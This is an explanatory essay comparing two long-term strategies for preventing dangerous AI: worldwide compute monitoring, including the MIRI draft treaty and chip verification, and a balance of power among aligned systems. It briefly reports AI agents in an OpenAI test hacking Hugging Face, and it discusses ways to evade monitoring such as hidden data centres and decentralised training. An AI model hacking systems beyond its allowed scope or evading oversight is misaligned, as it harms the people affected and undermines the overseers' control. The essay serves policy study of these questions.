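# Centralised monitoring or a balance of power: two strategies for preventing dangerous AI over the long term

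## The two strategies and why the time horizon matters

Some kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, either because somebody uses them to build a weapon or because they escape human control. Two broad strategies aim to prevent the development of dangerous AI for a century, not only for the next few years. Centralised monitoring restricts advanced computing worldwide and has one body monitor compliance. A balance of power lets several powerful AI systems exist and relies on them, and on the people behind them, to keep one another and any newcomer in check.

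Leading AI developers share the worry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Most remedies now under discussion concern the near future. But outlawing a dangerous system does not erase the knowledge of how to build it, so prevention may have to continue for a very long time.

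### Basic terms

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, often many billions of them, until the model performs well. Running a model means using the finished numbers to answer a question or do a task. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the total number used in training measures the size of a training run. Training a leading model uses a very large number of chips for weeks or months. The finished model is a file that anyone with a copy can run on far less hardware, so preventing the training of a dangerous model is a different task from preventing its use.

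An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what the people it answers to intend, even when nobody is observing it. Those people may not mean well, so a perfectly aligned system is still dangerous to everyone else if it answers to a would-be dictator.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. American officials now use the term much more loosely. President Trump signed an order in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). His preferred substitute, "super intelligence", covers any AI. An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems, also called recursive self-improvement. It could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else.

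### Centralised monitoring

Centralised monitoring is a worldwide regime, run by one body or a small coalition, that watches for forbidden AI development and stops it. It needs a rule that separates forbidden work from permitted work, a way of knowing where the world's advanced chips are and how they are being used, and enough power to shut down a violator. Its purpose is to prevent a breakout, in which a party secretly or openly resumes forbidden development. A secret breakout would probably be a covert project, which uses chips hidden from the monitoring system. The other parties then have a response window, the time in which they can act before the breakout becomes decisive.

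A temporary pause is less demanding than a long-lived regime because it has an end date, or a condition for ending, and the parties can sustain it with a level of goodwill that nobody would count on for a century. Pauses tend to build up an overhang of unused chips or techniques that would allow a sudden jump in capability if restraint ended. Under a long-lived regime, this overhang can grow for decades, so a collapse in year 60 could be worse than one in year 2.

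A state can regulate AI only within its jurisdiction. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a US law that would require tests of frontier models (the most advanced at the time) and let the government block unsafe ones. She also asked for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China. The ban would slow foreign developers but would not give anyone the right to inspect them.

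A single dominant state could also suppress everybody else's dangerous projects, but it would exempt itself. Under centralised monitoring, the governments that run the inspectorate submit to the same limits and inspections as the rest. In practice the two may be hard to tell apart. If a small coalition appointed all the inspectors and kept the only exempt data centres, outsiders could reasonably call it a dominant bloc.

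### A balance of power

A balance of power exists when no actor can overpower the others, because the others can resist it or join forces against it. Here, the actors are states or companies with powerful, well-aligned AI systems. They must prevent any one of them from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and they must also stop dangerous newcomers.

Many developers can exist without any such balance. If one developer had 60% of the world's AI compute and ten others had 4% each, the ten combined would still have only two-thirds as much as the leader. Two developers with half each would come closer to a balance, although compute is a rough proxy for power and leaves out armies, money and the quality of the models. At the Security Council meeting, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone may download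 and run, AsiaOne reported. Open release adds to the number of developers, but it is less clear that it produces a balance. A country that downloads a model does not get the chips to run it on the scale its rivals can, and the people whom the balancing powers would need to restrain can download it too.

Having many AI systems of equal power also does not help if attack is much easier than defence. The offence-defence balance describes how hard and expensive it is to attack compared with defending against the attack. Where it strongly favours attack, a small group with one dangerous system might do damage that ten well-meaning systems could not prevent.

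The two strategies depend on alignment to different degrees. An effective ban works even if nobody ever learns how to align a superintelligence, because nobody builds one. A balance of power needs several parties to solve alignment separately, and to keep solving it for each new generation of systems. Some proposals, such as one known as Plan A, combine monitoring with a balance of power.

### Singletons

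The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" helps to compare the two strategies. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

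Bostrom's concept of a singleton includes a world government but is much broader. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed out of sight. So would a moral code that spread everywhere because adopting it was in each actor's interest. For a moral code to qualify, Bostrom requires that enough agents accept it, that monitoring and enforcement are feasible, and that it prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across world society. A treaty regime could meet these conditions while every signatory kept its own government, laws and army. A treaty that covered only large training runs probably would not meet them and would be closer to a singleton for one purpose, since it would leave out taxation, territory and most other matters.

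According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and a race to build dangerous AI is one such problem. He later argued that worldwide monitoring may be the only protection against some technologies. If the AI powers in a balance of power agreed on common rules and reliably enforced them against every newcomer, they would have much of what makes a singleton by his definition, even though none of them ruled the others.

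Bostrom's main objection to singletons is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When a single state adopts a ruinous system, its neighbours may overtake it, people may leave, and better-run societies remain as models for reform. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to provide these checks, and it might last indefinitely if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. That would be a case of lock-in, a state of affairs, good or bad, that has become almost impossible to change. Durability is therefore an advantage in a prevention regime only if the regime is tolerable.

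### The arithmetic of duration

Suppose a strategy has the same chance *p* of failing irreversibly each year, independently of other years. A violation that inspectors catch in time does not count as a failure. The chance of avoiding failure is 1 − *p* for one year and (1 − *p*)^*T* for *T* years.

| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of lasting 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
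| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

For small *p* the result depends almost entirely on the product *pT*, because (1 − *p*)^*T* is very close to *e*^(−*pT*). A yearly failure rate of 1% over a century therefore gives about the same chance of lasting, 37%, as a rate of 0.1% over a millennium. To have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, a strategy needs a yearly failure rate of about 0.01%. A government that thinks ten years ahead could reasonably call a 1% rate a success, but over a century a strategy with that rate is more likely to fail than not.

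One of the two ways to avoid this is to reduce the failure rate over time. If the rate starts at 1% a year and halves every 20 years, the strategy has roughly a 75% chance of lasting for ever. If it halves only every 100 years, the chance falls to about 23%. In general, the yearly risks have to shrink fast enough that their sum over all future years is finite. A permanent arrangement, with no planned successor, has to meet this standard.

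The other option is to treat the strategy as a bridge that needs to last only until something safer can replace it. A bridge can be much less reliable than a permanent arrangement. One with a 1% yearly failure rate has an 82% chance of lasting 20 years, and if it leads to an arrangement with a 0.01% rate, the chance of getting through the whole millennium is about 74%. This calculation assumes that the safer arrangement exists and that the handover goes smoothly, and neither is guaranteed. If the safer arrangement is late, each further 20 years on the bridge reduces whatever chance remains by another 18%.

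Amodei's proposals of September 2026 belong with the bridges. The hardest of them is an international "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent. Such a limit would allow more time for safety work, but it leaves open what arrangement should be in place after that time runs out.

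The assumption that years are independent is false, and it can mislead in both directions. A war between the inspecting powers would raise the danger for decades, as would a discovery that let a small group train a dangerous model on ordinary hardware, since nobody can undo a discovery. A long quiet spell might tempt governments to cut the inspectors' budget. But inspectors who have caught several cheats may have learned how to catch the next one.

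Uncertainty about the yearly failure rate makes the long-run odds better than the average rate suggests. Suppose analysts think the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is 1%, but the chance of lasting a century is about 53% rather than 37%, because most of the failures occur at the higher rate and the strategy very probably survives at the lower one. The calculation can also avoid assuming that the years are independent by multiplying together the chance of getting through each year given that the strategy has lasted so far. The 37% figure is therefore not a forecast for any real treaty or alliance, though the yearly risks must still add up to something small.

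### Where things stood in December 2026

No government had adopted either strategy by December 2026, but people were publicly debating whether to slow AI down. Over the summer, AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, Berkowitz reported, while the investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. Trump, who regards AI leadership as a central part of the contest with China (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*), dismissed the calls and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). At the UN he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to the campaign group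 Future of Life Institute (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control did not justify a pause or new global governance.

Other governments wanted more. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers, none of them American or Chinese, asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. This was the closest any official text came to centralised monitoring that autumn, but it only called for exploring the idea. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Its four guardrails are human control over AI, openness about risks and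 incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use that keeps AI away from bad actors, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). None of these limits compute or names an enforcer. The United States and China, meanwhile, agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented in November as compatible with continued competition, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that when the two governments announced the channel in September, it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it.

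## The argument that only worldwide monitoring can prevent catastrophe

The best-known argument for centralised monitoring comes from Bostrom and applies to all dangerous technologies, including AI. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since people cannot un-invent a technology.

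Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the US government had banned nuclear research, physicists would have speculated about the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. An attempt to confiscate all glass and batteries would have missed some. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and police raid private homes looking for glass. In the pessimistic version, nuclear civil wars continue until nobody can build another bomb.

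The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

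- States cannot police their territory well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

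### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes is a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause it. The more destructive an attack is, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But civilisation probably would not survive if the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release.

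In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces, notably on submarines, that could survive an attack and retaliate, so neither had much to gain from attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever fired first might have escaped retaliation. Each side would then have had reason to fire simply out of fear that the other was about to.

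A type-2b catastrophe can happen without any powerful actor. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and the world warms by 15 or 20 degrees. Each driver contributes almost nothing to the disaster and has an everyday reason to keep driving.

Type-0 covers hidden risks. For example, a physics experiment might start a process that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely, but experts sometimes miscalculate. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had earlier needed to calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere,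 and they correctly concluded that it would not.

### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, make preventive policing extremely effective, or establish effective global governance. He rejects a general halt to invention because it is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe if it succeeded. He favours slowing particular dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but if destruction remains easier than protection, this would only delay catastrophe.

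Changing people's motives would reduce Type-1 risk only modestly. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there are 8,000 such people worldwide. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require to devastate civilisation. If the number lies between one and a million, with equal probability for each factor of ten, 8,000 potential attackers are enough in about 65% of cases. Halving their number lowers this only to 60%. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by roughly 5% or 10%. Motives matter more in a Type-2a case, where changing those of two or three governments might be enough.

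That leaves policing and governance, and neither can replace the other. A government with perfect control of its own territory can still launch a first strike, and a treaty between governments does not stop a lone attacker whom no police force is watching. Bostrom concludes that, for a pathogen that could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means of stopping its own citizens, so the world would need near-perfect policing everywhere and an authority able to insist on it. This authority need not be a world government. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter version of the argument by Bostrom and van der Merwe, equates effective global governance with a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense.

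### The "high-tech panopticon"

To show what extreme policing could look like, Bostrom describes a world in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones upload video and sound continuously, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. Anything suspicious goes to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces. Bostrom calculates that at an assumed future price of about US$140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year.

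Bostrom also argues against waiting until a black ball appears. The superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades and still achieved only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a discovery in biology could leave only hours or days of warning. One compromise is to build the system early and leave most of it switched off. He concedes that this creates the machinery for "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring the consent of several independent parties before anyone can use the system.

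Bostrom's position on the panopticon is conditional, although readers have often taken it for a recommendation. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, a general ability to survive black balls requires both policing and governance. That gives a reason to strengthen both, in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he does not judge whether this reason outweighs the reasons against. Among the reasons against, he lists the risks that despots become safe from rebellion, that majorities stamp out unpopular ways of life, and that the world order has a single point of failure. In the meantime he suggests narrower measures, such as closer oversight of biology laboratories.

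Bostrom also does not favour a permanent ban on advanced AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people now alive, who would gain enormously from better medicine, and finds that long delays are worthwhile only under fairly special assumptions. It lists ways a pause could backfire, including a strong control apparatus that pushes the future in a totalitarian direction.

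### Which type is AI?

Bostrom counts a disaster as a Type-0 accident only if the key actors would have gone ahead even with good coordination between them. A training run that produces a misaligned system may not qualify, even though nobody intends the harm. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. Its leaders might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first, which would make the resulting accident Type-2a. He puts a race to superintelligence in the same category, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to somebody more reckless. By this test, most of the misalignment risk that developers were discussing in 2026 is Type-2a, because they had already warned of the danger in public and were asking for a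 collective slowdown.

A true Type-0 case would be a system that was dangerous even though it had passed every test a careful and unhurried world would have run. The relevant monitoring would involve inspecting the models, training methods and test results of the few developers able to train such a system, and this inspection can only be as good as the tests.

A race between states calls for inspectors whom both sides trust and someone with the power to act on their findings. More surveillance of ordinary citizens would not help, and Bostrom thinks it could make conflict between states worse. The comparison with a first strike also assumes that racing is in each state's interest. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about a paper by Roussel and colleagues (2026), argues instead that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If so, inspectors would mainly have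 to reassure governments that already wanted to stop, which is much easier than coercing reluctant ones.

The closest match to easy nukes is a cheap AI model that could guide an untrained person through making a pandemic pathogen. Anyone with a copy would then be a potential threat, rather than just a handful of developers.

How intrusive the monitoring has to be depends on the hardware that dangerous AI needs. As long as it needs a large data centre, inspectors can watch buildings and chips. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom mentions a joint American and Chinese pause in which inspectors check that the biggest AI centres are idle. This would seriously intrude on the owners of those centres and on the two governments' military secrets, but inspectors would not have to monitor what people say at home, as the panopticon would for 8 billion people.

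Monitoring chips would involve monitoring people once someone could train or run a dangerous system on hardware that ordinary people own. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause holds until superintelligence can run on consumer-grade machines, "making it ungovernable". Even then, monitoring everyone is necessary only if causing harm requires no other scarce ingredient. For instance, someone with a pathogen design still needs DNA, and Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. There may be no such ingredient for a system that does its damage entirely through computers. A ban on research into better AI algorithms would also involve monitoring people from the first day, though only researchers.

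### Disputes over the premises

Very few people want mass destruction, and those few also need the skill to carry it out. Many terrorists have political aims that the end of civilisation would not serve, so governments can deter them or bargain with them. Bostrom replies that the cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. One such group is enough to cause a catastrophe if the technology is sufficiently destructive, so their rarity is much less reassuring when a weapon could kill billions of people rather than thousands. A capable AI model could also supply the skill that such groups have mostly lacked.

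In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the apocalyptic residual is not fixed. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people who want civilisation to end, so heavy surveillance could produce more of them. His main illustration is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who loses her father to the violence of the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The mechanism is plausible, but this illustration is fictional and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The same arithmetic that limits the benefit of shrinking the residual also limits the harm from enlarging it. In the example above, doubling it from 8,000 to 16,000 people raises the risk from 65% to 70%. The effect would matter more if surveillance embittered the people who run the laboratories or the monitoring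 system.

Another dispute concerns the condition that technological development continues. Governments could halt a dangerous line of research without halting everything else, and the urn metaphor obscures this option by making each draw a surprise, though Bostrom accepts that people may get clues about a ball before they draw it. A halt to one line of AI research would still need global monitoring, because it has to hold in every country with the necessary chips. But the monitoring would cover one technology instead of being a general system of surveillance, which is much less to ask for. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues instead that better defences can make the world less vulnerable.

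A narrow regime works only if somebody can identify the dangerous capabilities in advance. Ćirković thinks that researchers could map the space of possible technologies, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He points out that a car mechanic can find a fault by knowing what each group of parts does, without knowing every part. He answers the objection that technology is too complex to map by saying that experts have often declared things impossible that later became routine, and that the burden of proof is on the sceptic. This is a weak answer, since many difficult things have stayed difficult, and he admits that it does not show the problem to be solvable. The apocalyptic residual could also use a good map to find the black balls. AI is an easier case than most, because people have already spotted the danger and large training runs need equipment that is hard to hide, whereas the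 panopticon is meant for black balls that nobody foresaw.

The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of the killing power of weapons and found that it rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles had about the same killing power per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

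This is good evidence against a gradual increase in danger, but weaker evidence against a black ball, which would be a break in the trend. In the easy-nukes world, the same chart would have shown no sign of danger before Szilard's discovery. Cost figures can also mislead. One reader of Hanson's post pointed to the nuclear weapons left in eastern Europe after the Soviet collapse and observed that thieves do not pay for what they steal. Similarly, someone who copies an AI model's file does not pay what the developer spent on training it.

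Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law". If policymakers plan around unlikely extremes, they have to weigh extreme scenarios that favour more governance against those that favour less, and they have no reliable way to do it. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of governance because he considers them well known. Hanson replies that futurists should search for unfamiliar downsides as hard as they search for unfamiliar benefits. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he later described one such downside, a world government that is good at its job but has the wrong goals. Bostrom's argument does not settle how the extreme scenarios compare, because that depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and he gives no figure for that. The comparison is easier for a regime that watches only large data centres, since it would give its operators far less power over everyone else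 than a panopticon would.

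## What a global restriction on computing would forbid, and how it would be checked

Monitoring data centres instead of people is possible only because advanced AI depends on scarce hardware. Developers improve AI by using more compute, better data and better algorithms (the methods by which a system learns). Anyone who has the data and algorithms can copy them, but compute requires advanced chips, which are physical objects that very few companies can make.

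Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that the supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. The American company NVIDIA designs the vast majority of the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process that most AI chips use. Two or three companies dominate production of the special memory the chips need. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would have more factories to watch in future.

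Large data centres are also hard to hide. An H100, the NVIDIA chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity, draws about 700 watts, similar to an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city, and its transmission lines are visible in satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

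Computing would be a better target for restriction than electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms, which take up too little space when stored, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND.

A developer could try to avoid detection by spreading a training run over many small machines. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model and still used specialised AI chips. It also cites an estimate that one frontier run would need 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. No government could enlist that many devices in secret. For now, a restriction on frontier training need not cover home computers, but this will change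 if the compute needed for a dangerous system keeps falling.

### From reporting to dismantling

The mildest restriction would require developers to disclose their largest models, the compute they used to train them and the results of safety tests. It would forbid only concealment, but it would give other governments a record to check later claims against.

A stricter rule would also control where chips go. The Chip Security Act, a bill still before the US Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The bill is meant to keep American chips away from China, but a worldwide regime could apply the same kind of check to everyone.

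A compute cap limits how many FLOP any training run may use. Andrea Miotti proposed a global cap in 2023, and the draft by Scher and colleagues builds on the same idea. Under a cap alone, developers could still get more out of the permitted compute by improving their algorithms. A halt is meant to prevent this by restricting research as well.

The most severe option, sometimes called Plan S, is to dismantle the chip supply chain. Krueger called for this in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (April 2026). In one variant, governments stop the production of new AI chips and let the existing ones wear out, which typically takes a few years. In another, they destroy the existing chips too.

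The main argument for dismantling is that it gives other countries more time to respond if one breaks the agreement. A country that already has the chips could do so quickly, whereas Scher and colleagues think that one without chips or factories might need a decade or more to build them. Inspectors would also have an easier job, because they would look for chip factories, which are large and rare, rather than work out what millions of chips are computing. The drawback is that everyone loses the safe uses of AI along with the dangerous ones. Some of the same manufacturing processes also make chips for smartphones, so the damage could spread beyond AI.

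Scher and colleagues decided against dismantling chips because they think monitoring can ensure the chips are used safely. If they are right, dismantling would destroy a lot of value for a modest gain in safety. But if inspectors cannot reliably tell permitted work from forbidden work, every chip left in service gives a future violator a head start.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their November 2025 draft is the most detailed proposal for a halt. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries, and a technical body would run the inspections.

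The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can say in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the limits apply to the size of the run:

- The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs advance approval, and inspectors may monitor it.
- Anyone may carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without telling the inspectors.
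- For models that already exist when the agreement starts, the draft bans further training above 10^23 FLOP.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the proposed ban's threshold. Many of those models are free to download, so governments cannot stop people from running them. The limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they describe all their numbers as guesses that need more study.

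To get approval for a medium-sized run, a developer would hand over the training code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities.

Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate how long groups of different sizes would take to reach the two main thresholds, and set a target date for finding each size:

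| Capacity in H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The treaty text instead sets a single deadline of 120 days for groups of every size. Two years looks more realistic for the smallest groups, which are the hardest to find.

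The 16-chip rule discourages violations but does not prevent them. Two years of computing is a long wait for a company in a race, but a patient group could wait that long under a regime that lasts for decades. Decentralised training could shorten the wait. It has already reached 0.1% of the computing used in a frontier run. If a frontier run takes about 10^27 FLOP, that is about 10^24 FLOP, which is the draft's limit. Partly for this reason, the draft bans research into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities.

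Owners would keep their chips, but large data centres would be open to inspectors, and owners of smaller groups of chips would have to move them to a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If inspectors could not verify what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Members could generally buy chips from one another, but sales to outsiders would normally be refused. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country might join, build its own factories and then leave.

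The research limits would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, training methods that evade the monitoring, the manufacture of AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient chips. The technical body would decide which work in these areas to ban and which to allow under supervision. Each member would have to punish violations in its own territory.

### What stays legal, and how the halt would end

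People could keep using the AI models that existed when the agreement began. Researchers could develop AI for particular purposes, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, and the technical body could allow some of these projects to exceed the cap.

Allowing people to run existing models was safer in 2025 than it is now. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence. Once models can do AI research, inspectors have to monitor how people use them as well as what they train, which is more intrusive and may be impossible. Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that delay would make it less effective.

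A member that suspects another of a violation can demand an explanation within five days and can then request a challenge inspection, for which the host must open the site within 24 hours. Each country can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. Each inspection also needs the agreement of both the United States and China, so either can block one on its own territory. To compensate, the draft lets both countries run their own intelligence operations and gives them everything the inspectors learn.

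The coalition can respond to a violation by imposing extra monitoring, requiring the violator to give up hardware, or calling for economic sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A state that takes such action must explain it publicly and stop when the threat has gone, and may not use it to change a government or take territory. The other members promise not to retaliate.

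A nuclear-armed state might not keep that promise after a strike on its own data centres. Scher and colleagues' precedents for using force are attacks on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. They also discuss North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, built a bomb and kept its weapons despite sanctions. Force is therefore a more credible threat against a small outsider than against one of the two countries that lead the coalition.

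A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would remain open to attack if it worked towards superintelligence.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of success behind them and broadly agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong protection against misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build it. The halt is meant to be temporary, but nobody knows how long it would have to last, and they think it could be decades. They accept that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a rival's covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

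### Six ways to check compliance

Baker and colleagues asked how states that distrust each other could check compliance with any rule on large AI projects. Developers and data-centre owners would declare what they were doing. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declarations were accurate, that declared models and data obeyed the rules, that known data centres were doing no undeclared work, and that there were no undeclared data centres. Such a system would be about as strong as its weakest check, because a violator will cheat wherever it is easiest.

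The paper finds six largely independent ways to verify compliance. One uses features inside the chips, two use separate devices, and three rely on people. Each could in principle be enough by itself.

Security features inside the chips would give the most direct evidence. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could sign a record of each task, for example to certify that a model came from particular code and data. Confidential computing lets inspectors run an agreed test on a model without seeing the model. Chips could even be designed to block forbidden work, which would make a hidden data centre useless for that work.

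These features are only as trustworthy as the chip, and the chip may come from a company the inspectors have reason to distrust. Researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of several leading manufacturers, and a hardware flaw usually cannot be repaired after the chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Limited versions of these features already exist, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some in a trial with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues doubted that the current or next generation of chips would be secure enough against a determined state.

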